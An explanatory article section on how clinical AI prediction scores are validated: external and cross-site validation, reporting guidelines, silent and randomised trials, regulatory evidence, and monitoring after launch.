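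A validation study should estimate the AUC separately in subgroups. If 15% of the 867 patients are over 80, that group has about 26 cases, and an AUC of 0.90 in that group would have an interval from 0.82 to 0.98. An interval 0.1 wide would require 246 patients over 80, so the study would have to enrol 1,640 people or recruit extra patients in that age group. Many studies can't do either, but they should still report the subgroup's AUC with its interval, because the overall AUC could hide poor performance in older people.

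### New time, new place, new setting

Testing a score at a later date in the hospital that built it is temporal validation, and testing it at another hospital is geographic validation. Van Calster and colleagues count both as external. Collins and colleagues count it as internal validation when a team splits its own development data by date or centre. The label matters less than whether the model was finished before the test patients arrived.

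Temporal validation can reveal overfitting and drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe drift in EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, but the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8% while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. By the end, the model predicted almost three times as many deaths as occurred. However, a later test at the same hospital usually involves the same scanners, expert panel and referral habits, so it can't expose a shortcut that depends on any of them.

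Equipment and patients differ between sites, and a single new site may not be typical. Researchers tested one model that predicts COVID-19 deaths in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. Its AUC averaged 0.77, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87 for a new cohort. The ratio of observed to expected deaths averaged 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. So in a new cohort, the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half as many.

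When a score is used in a new setting, such as a screening clinic instead of a referral hospital, the biggest change is in the patients. Riley and colleagues distinguish reproducibility, tested in patients like those in the development cohort, from transportability, tested in a deliberately different population. They also relay advice to measure how similar the development and validation groups are, so that readers know which of these a study has tested.

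Bertsimas and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration depends partly on the patients, so success in one or two outside cohorts may mean only that those patients had a similar spread of risks to the development patients. The link reported earlier between dissimilar patients and worse calibration comes from models predicting whether cancer would return after liver surgery. It appeared even though all six hospitals were academic centres, in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, France and Austria, and all the patients had the same kind of operation.

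The researchers advised hospitals choosing among published models to prefer one from a hospital whose patients had similar outcomes. Calibration error increased with the difference in average outcomes between the two hospitals, with correlations of 0.80 for patients who had surgery alone and 0.74 for those who also had chemotherapy. Models from similar hospitals also had higher net benefit.

These correlations are less certain than they look, because each hospital appears in many of the pairs. The study is also about prognosis, and mainly about calibration, so it is weak evidence of how far a diagnostic AUC would fall. But its central point doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a score does well at a second hospital that resembles the first, researchers have learned little about how it would do at a third that resembles neither.

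### Holding out one hospital at a time

When data from several hospitals exist, developers can test how well their recipe travels before they ship anything. The method is internal-external cross-validation. With five hospitals it works like this:

1. Set hospital A aside, and fit a model to the patients from B, C, D and E, including any selection of inputs and tuning of settings.
2. Test that model on hospital A, and record its AUC and calibration.
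3. Do the same for each of the other hospitals in turn.
4. Fit the final model to the patients from all five.

With data from five hospitals, leave-one-hospital-out cross-validation trains five models, as ordinary five-fold cross-validation does, but each fold is a whole hospital. The model tested on hospital B has had no training data from B, so it can't raise its score by recognising B's scanner.

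It also produces a result for every site, which shows how much performance varies. Suppose the five AUCs are 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.84 and 0.79, each from 60 cases and 240 controls. Their average is 0.86 and their standard deviation is 0.043. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 0.031, so the standard deviation of the true AUCs between hospitals is about √(0.043² − 0.031²) = 0.03. Five hospitals give only a rough estimate of this, and van Leeuwen's figure of 0.055 for cardiovascular models would also be compatible with these results. The hospital at 0.79 deserves a closer look because it may have a different scanner or a different definition of the disease. An ordinary random split would have hidden its lower AUC in the average.

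Collins and colleagues favour this approach over setting one dataset aside during development, which they consider wasteful unless the data are very large. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend it, and they question journals that require every development paper to include an external validation, since a team can satisfy the rule by reporting the one setting where its model did well.

Leave-one-hospital-out cross-validation doesn't replace a test of the finished model. Like any cross-validation, it evaluates other models, in this case each fitted to four of the five hospitals. Hospitals that share data also tend to be alike, perhaps because they belong to one research network and follow one protocol. A hospital outside the network could differ from all five by more than they differ from each other.

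### Uncertainty about the model itself

The confidence intervals in an ordinary external validation allow for the limited number of test patients. They don't allow for the limited number of development patients, although a different development sample would have produced a different model. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, proposed measuring the two parts separately:

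total variance = variance between plausible versions of the model + average sampling variance of each version

They used data from a trial in heart attack patients to predict death within 30 days. They fitted a logistic regression with six predictors to 1,231 patients from one region, 99 of whom died, and tested it on 1,717 patients from another, 95 of whom died. They then drew 5,000 sets of weights compatible with the development data and calculated each performance measure for every set on the same test patients. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

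| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | Share of variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

With the same patients and predictors, the model's share ranges from 12% to 78% depending on the performance measure. Different sets of weights tend to put patients in a similar order, so the AUC changes only moderately. But if all the weights are somewhat too large, every prediction is too extreme, and the calibration slope measures this directly. For net benefit relative to the better of treating everyone and treating no one, the model's share was 58% at a threshold of 2% and 26% at 10%.

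More test patients can reduce only the part of the uncertainty that comes from validation. Even with unlimited test patients, the interval for the calibration slope would still extend about 0.41 on either side of the estimate, compared with 0.46 in the study. A team would therefore gain more from additional development data if it cares about calibration, and from a larger validation if it cares about the AUC.

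For a hospital adopting one frozen model, the usual interval is the right one, because how the model might have turned out makes no difference to its patients. Sadatsafavi and colleagues accept that the model in use must be assessed as it stands, but argue that models often go through new versions, so a national committee that recommends one because of its good calibration slope may find that the next version behaves quite differently. The wider interval is therefore most useful to committees and developers. Calculating it also requires information about the uncertainty of the weights, which a hospital testing a commercial product usually can't get and which is missing for many published models.

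### What the guidelines ask for

Three guidelines cover most of what a sound external validation requires. Two list what researchers should report, and the third helps readers judge whether a result is likely to be biased. Trials that compare care with and without a score have separate guidelines.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of how accurately an AI test diagnoses a disease. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues published it in September 2025, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, after consulting more than 240 people. 18 of its items are new or modified from the 2015 checklist for diagnostic tests in general. According to *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology*, a guide for dental radiologists, these items cover where the dataset came from, how people labelled it, how the images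 were preprocessed, and how the system performed on external data.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a prediction model. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026), a heart transplant study, includes a completed copy. Researchers should report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis, and performance estimates with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. They should also report any differences in performance between clusters such as hospitals, but only if they examined those differences, so a study can comply fully without comparing its sites.

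PROBAST+AI is the tool for readers. Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025), in *PROBAST+AI*, set out 16 questions about how a team developed a model and 18 about how it evaluated it. Several match the steps above:

- Did the researchers define and assess the outcome in a similar way for all participants?
- Did they assess it without knowing the predictor data?
- If they split the data, is there evidence that they avoided leakage?

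Asking the first two questions would reveal the verification bias in the example and that the panel saw the scores. A reader can answer them only if the paper describes how patients got their diagnoses, which is why the reporting guidelines matter. But full reporting doesn't make a study sound. If only flagged patients had a biopsy, the reported sensitivity will be wrong even if the paper clearly states who had one.

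### How well studies comply

Compliance with reporting guidelines is poor in most reviews, though the reviews are hard to compare. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* scored 53 studies. Those with traditional statistical models met 38% of the original TRIPOD items on average, and those with machine learning met 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items. These percentages aren't fully comparable because they come from different checklists, and TRIPOD+AI came out four years after the pandemic began, so many of the teams couldn't have followed it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of 28 studies in cancer care, average adherence to TRIPOD+AI was 60%. Some of the gap between 28% and 60% may come from how the reviewers scored, and *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a common scoring system to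 make such figures comparable.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* covers 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care. An AUC was available for 64 of them, but only 38 reported calibration, and 37 assessed clinical usefulness with a decision curve or a similar method. About half of the studies therefore gave doctors no way to tell whether 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% went on to have the predicted outcome.

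*Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* judged 94% of the 34 studies it reviewed to be at high risk of bias in how they tested the model, typically because they had no external data. The reference standard used for diagnosis was a smaller problem, with about three-quarters of the studies at low risk of bias.

There is little sign so far that the guidelines have changed what researchers write. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, describes an analysis that checked abstracts from two 18-month periods against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. No abstract met all four. Fewer than one in five gave a performance estimate with a confidence interval, and that share was no higher in the second period. Abstracts are short, so some of the missing intervals may be in the full papers.

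Results by site are among the results that studies report least often. In the review of 28 cancer care studies, only five (18%) adequately reported how performance varied between groups of patients or hospitals, and most gave little information about whether the people judging outcomes knew the predictions.

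## What can only a prospective study show?

Even a well-designed external validation on stored records uses patients whose data are already on file. In live care, the score has to work with the data available when a doctor decides, and someone has to act on the score.

In stored data from the second hospital, the invented score flags 91 of 100 cases at the 10% threshold. If 6% of patients have no usable scan, and for a tenth of the others the score arrives after the doctor has decided, it flags 77 of the 100 in time. If doctors act on four out of five of those flags, the score affects the care of 62 patients. Doctors would have found some of those 62 without it, and earlier treatment will help only some of the rest. The AUC calculated from the stored data doesn't reflect any of these losses.

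Stored records can also hide delays. A hospital database may list a blood result under the time a nurse drew the sample, although the laboratory reported it three hours later. A validation on stored data then lets the score use a result that no doctor had yet seen.

### Running the score in silence

In a silent trial, the software scores patients as they arrive, but doctors don't see the scores, so patients get their usual care and a wrong score harms nobody. According to the review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, this stage tests whether the inputs arrive reliably and whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

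*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed at this stage. It read ultrasound images of babies' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones would need surgery to clear a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-back images from the development data, but 0.50 when the team ran it silently on new patients in Toronto from August to December 2020. It flagged every kidney in the silent trial, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 0%.

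The new patients were younger than the earlier ones, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the blocked kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each baby's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. Most of the problem came from the file format. The development images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before scoring them, the AUC rose to 0.85. A random split of the development data could not have exposed this fault, because all the development images were JPEGs.

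The 0.85 comes from the same patients in whom the team found the fault, so it may be slightly too high. Kwong and colleagues therefore retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial with 202 patients. The AUC was 0.91. They had set the threshold to reach a sensitivity of 90%, and in the trial sensitivity was 97%, but specificity was only 54%.

A more recent silent trial found a much smaller loss. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a warning score for 90 days in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. The score predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest, so it isn't diagnostic, but it depends on live data in the same way. Every 30 minutes it used up to 550 variables per child from the hospital's record system. If a request for data failed, it used the last saved values.

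The score detected 73% of 99 emergencies 1 to 24 hours ahead, compared with 80% in stored data from 2021 and 2022. The 95% interval was 64% to 81%, so the drop could be due to chance. The unit's existing rule-based tool detected 39%, and staff identified 23% in their twice-daily meetings about high-risk patients. But only 4% of the score's alerts came within 24 hours before an emergency, and the hospital learned this before nurses had to respond to them.

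A silent trial can't show how doctors would respond to a flag. It may also undercount the cases that the score flags and doctors miss, because nobody orders a biopsy for a patient flagged only by a hidden score. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025, with wide differences in how researchers described and justified them, and no formal guidelines for running one.

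The next step is usually a small study in which some doctors see the score. DECIDE-AI, the reporting guideline for this stage, covers the clinical setting, the users, how they work with the system, and any safety problems. The users matter because the same score can help one doctor and not another. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, cite a study of radiologists who read chest X-rays with help from AI. The stronger radiologists continued to perform well, but the weaker ones did not necessarily improve.

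### Accuracy against goals set in advance

In a prospective accuracy study, researchers enrol patients as they arrive, score them in the clinic and give them all the reference standard. Before enrolling the first patient, they state the sensitivity and specificity the score must reach.

The best-known example is the 2018 trial of IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics in the United States. Trained clinic staff took the photographs, and a specialist reading centre made the reference diagnosis from more extensive images. The goals were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%), specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), and 96.1% of participants had usable images.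 The FDA authorised the system that year, and it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI system on the American market.

The sensitivity estimate met its goal, but the lower end of its interval did not, so the true figure could be a few points below 85%. The trial didn't compare clinics with and without the system, so it can't show whether the system led more patients to see an eye doctor or fewer to lose their sight.

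Some prospective studies let doctors act on the score in every patient. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one, the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. Any examination above a preset score then went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus the AI system did better than two radiologists alone. Because doctors followed up women whom only the software had flagged, the study could count cancers that both radiologists had missed, which a silent trial usually can't.

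### Randomising care with and without the score

A randomised trial randomly assigns patients, clinics or days to care with or without the score. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so a clear difference in outcomes can be attributed to the score.

MASAI, a trial in the Swedish breast-screening programme, randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, the Transpara software first scored each examination. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. If nine examinations in ten need one reading instead of two, the number of readings falls by 45%. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports an actual reduction of 44%.

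This saving would not be worthwhile if radiologists missed more cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin, so the trial met this standard, but it doesn't establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

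Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, which together with the sensitivities implies that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The AI group thus had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and finding them early may have helped those women. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm. Longer follow-up is needed to tell these apart and to measure the effect on deaths from breast cancer.

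Two other large trials, both published in 2026, found no benefit on their main outcomes. The LungIMPACT trial, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, tested software that moves suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. The researchers switched this function on or off at random from day to day and analysed 93,326 X-rays requested in primary care. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days whether the function was on or off. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with it on and 46 days with it off, a difference that chance could easily explain.

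The trial was large enough to make this null result informative. The ratio of average times to a CT scan was 0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02, so the function shortened the wait by 7% at most, or roughly four days. A likely explanation is that reordering the queue saves only the time an X-ray spends waiting for a radiologist, while most of the 53 days went on other steps. AI was available to radiologists in both groups, so the trial tested only the reordering and not whether AI helped them spot cancers.

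Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, tested a stethoscope designed to detect heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. They ran a cluster trial, which randomised whole family practices in the UK. This design suits a tool that changes a doctor's habits, since a doctor who has used it on one patient may examine the next one differently. According to Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients received the stethoscopes and training, and 109 practices carried on as usual.

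The rate of new heart failure diagnoses in the AI practices was 0.94 times the rate in the other practices (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). StatsChat (2026), a statistics blog, concluded that this was not good evidence of a benefit. Health Tech World's *AI stethoscope detects serious heart conditions faster in primary care, study finds* (2026) reports that many doctors did not use the device consistently, but that it found more disease when they used it as intended. The number of examinations supports the report of inconsistent use. Doctors carried out nearly 13,000 in a year, according to Imperial College London's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, or about one for every 54 registered patients. With so little use, even an excellent device could hardly change the diagnosis rate for a whole practice.

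The better results among patients whom doctors examined with the device are weaker evidence, because doctors probably chose patients with symptoms, who are more likely to have heart disease whichever stethoscope is used. Comparing all the practices as randomised avoids this problem. It also estimates the effect of supplying the device to practices, which a health service would want to know before buying it for everyone.

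Most published trials look more favourable than these two. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found positive results for the main outcome in 70 of 86 trials (81%). But Maru (2025) followed registered studies of medical AI and found that nearly 80% of the completed ones had disclosed no findings within three years. If disappointing results are more likely to stay unpublished, the share of all trials with positive results is lower than 81%. The reporting of published trials is also incomplete. Olsen's *Few randomized clinical trials have been conducted for healthcare machine learning tools* describes a review of 41 trials, none of which fully followed CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI.

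### How an accurate score can harm patients

A score can rank patients correctly and still lead doctors to treat the wrong ones. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital that treats everyone with a certain advanced cancer with radiotherapy and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited most.

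Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, 70 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without it, 70 in the slow-growing group still survive, but only 20 in the fast-growing group do. If the hospital uses the model to withhold radiotherapy from the fast-growing group, 20 more patients die, but the model's AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened. Anyone monitoring only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

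Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. For example, a model might sort 2,000 people who have never had preventive treatment into 1,000 with a 30% risk of a heart attack and 1,000 with a 10% risk. Doctors then give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 150 heart attacks. The two groups now have risks of 15% and 10%, so they are harder to tell apart, and the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. If a hospital withdrew the model because of this fall, it would lose a tool that was helping to prevent heart attacks.

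Good calibration doesn't show that a model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes. Either doctors are treating the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. A model that predicts a 30% risk and prompts effective treatment should therefore look badly calibrated afterwards.

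The proofs cover the simple case where the model divides patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Real hospitals treat some patients and not others, so a rise or fall in the AUC may be harder to interpret. In both situations, the outcomes used to judge the score are partly the result of using it.

Using a score can change the data used to evaluate it, most directly when the score predicts future events. For example, if an Epic Sepsis Model alert leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert counts as a false positive. A diagnostic score can't change whether a patient already has a tumour, but it does change who gets a biopsy. If doctors rely on the invented score and stop ordering biopsies for patients below the threshold, verification bias will push the measured sensitivity towards 100%.

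A silent trial avoids the problem because the score can't affect anyone's care. Once doctors use the score, van Amsterdam and colleagues consider the best test to be a cluster trial, which gives randomly chosen doctors access to the score. Comparing outcomes before and after the launch is weaker because other policies may have changed at the same time.

### What regulators require, and the evidence they get

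Neither American nor European law generally requires a randomised trial of a diagnostic score. In the United States, a manufacturer can use the FDA's 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective study, if its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. A device without such a predecessor can go through the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. Sivakumar and colleagues counted 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by June 2024, of which 924 came through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and 4 through premarket approval.

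The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation of every device, but the manufacturer can often base it on existing data. The general requirement to run a new clinical investigation applies mainly to implants and devices in the highest-risk class. Manufacturers must also issue public safety notices when they correct a problem with a device in use. The EU's AI Act also requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems after they go on sale. Sivakumar and colleagues note that makers of medical devices may use their existing monitoring systems for this.

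The public evidence for American devices is thin. Sivakumar and colleagues found FDA summaries for 717 radiology devices. Manufacturers had tested 33 (5%) prospectively and 56 (8%) with a human user, although doctors use most of these devices alongside their own judgment. Only six devices had prospective testing, clinical testing and testing with a human user. The summaries may leave out some tests, so the true numbers may be higher.

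In their 2026 census of 1,357 devices, Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues could link only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices to a registered trial. Across all specialties, 28 of the 34 registered trials used accuracy or another indirect measure as their main outcome, and about three-quarters had fewer than 500 participants. Evidence is also limited for eye disease. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 36 products in Europe, Australia and America that analyse eye images. Seven had no peer-reviewed evidence, and only 38% of the 131 published studies were independent of the manufacturer.

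*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and year of clearance.

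Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar pattern in the raw figures for 903 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. The link was much weaker after adjustment for other device features. For a typical device, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

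Recalls are also a poor measure of whether a score is accurate. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of standalone software, which suggests that many recalls had little to do with the model. A score that misses cases at a new hospital may never trigger a recall, because nobody there is counting the missed cases. The recall studies give reason to be suspicious of untested devices, but they can't show how much harm a prospective study would have prevented.

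Abulibdeh and colleagues propose requiring manufacturers to test a device on diverse stored data before clearance, then in a prospective study of at least 500 patients, and then in a trial of patient outcomes with at least 2,000. Manufacturers can reply that their software changes so fast that the tested version may be out of use before a trial ends. The proposed sizes are also too small for rare outcomes. At the rate in MASAI's control group, 2,000 women would have three or four interval cancers, far too few to compare two ways of reading mammograms. For a score that flags a common disease, 2,000 patients might be enough.

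### Watching a score after launch

Clearance and even a good trial apply only to the score as it was when it was assessed. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, reviewed 39 publications on how to check that a score in use still works. Only nine described a method tried in a clinic, and the one guideline they found gave little advice on which statistics to use.

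Direct monitoring compares the scores with confirmed diagnoses, using measures such as sensitivity, PPV and AUC. It measures performance itself, but the diagnoses may arrive late or never. Indirect monitoring tracks the inputs, the distribution of scores or the share of patients flagged. It needs no diagnoses, so it can raise an alarm quickly, but Andersen and colleagues warn that changes in these measures are an unreliable guide to actual performance.

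The invented scanner upgrade lowered the score's sensitivity from 0.91 to 0.80. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 67 confirmed cases. At a prevalence of 20%, it would have to test about 335 patients, which takes a little over three months at 100 patients a month. A screening clinic with a prevalence of 2% would need nearly three years at the same pace. If confirming a missed case takes two years of follow-up, as in mammography, the delay is longer still.

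The upgrade also cut the share of patients flagged from 44% to 29%. About 82 patients are enough to detect that change, so the hospital could notice it within a month, before confirming any diagnoses. But the share would also fall if family doctors began referring healthier patients, in which case the score might be working properly. A drop in the share flagged is therefore a reason to check the equipment and confirm some diagnoses, including those of a random sample of unflagged patients.

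Frequent checks bring false alarms. If the hospital tests for a change every month at the 5% level, a stable score will set off at least one alarm in 46% of years. A stricter limit reduces the false alarms but makes real declines slower to detect. Someone has to decide how many missed cases are acceptable while the evidence accumulates, and Andersen and colleagues found that official bodies offer little help with that decision.

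Software updates are easier to plan for than gradual drift, because the hospital can know the date in advance. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of Transpara. The AUC rose from 0.908 to 0.928 between versions for screen-detected and interval cancers combined. The share of examinations with the top score of 10 rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%, so indirect monitoring of that share would have shown almost nothing.

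Individual women's results changed much more. With the new version, 58 screen-detected cancers rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. Among the 200 interval cancers, the number with a 10 fell only from 90 to 89, but 24 had lost the top score and 23 had gained it. Of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, 963 scored 10 with the new version, up from 774 with the old one. An update that improves the average can therefore still miss cancers that the old version caught.

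The FDA lets manufacturers describe planned updates in advance, in a "predetermined change control plan", so that they don't need a new clearance for each one. Before switching to a new version, a hospital can still run it silently beside the old one, or score a set of its own past patients with both, and examine the patients whose results differ. The hospital also needs to know which version the published evidence covers. MASAI finished enrolling two years before the newer Transpara version became available, so its results come from older software. Only 27% of the studies in the eye-imaging review reported the model version.
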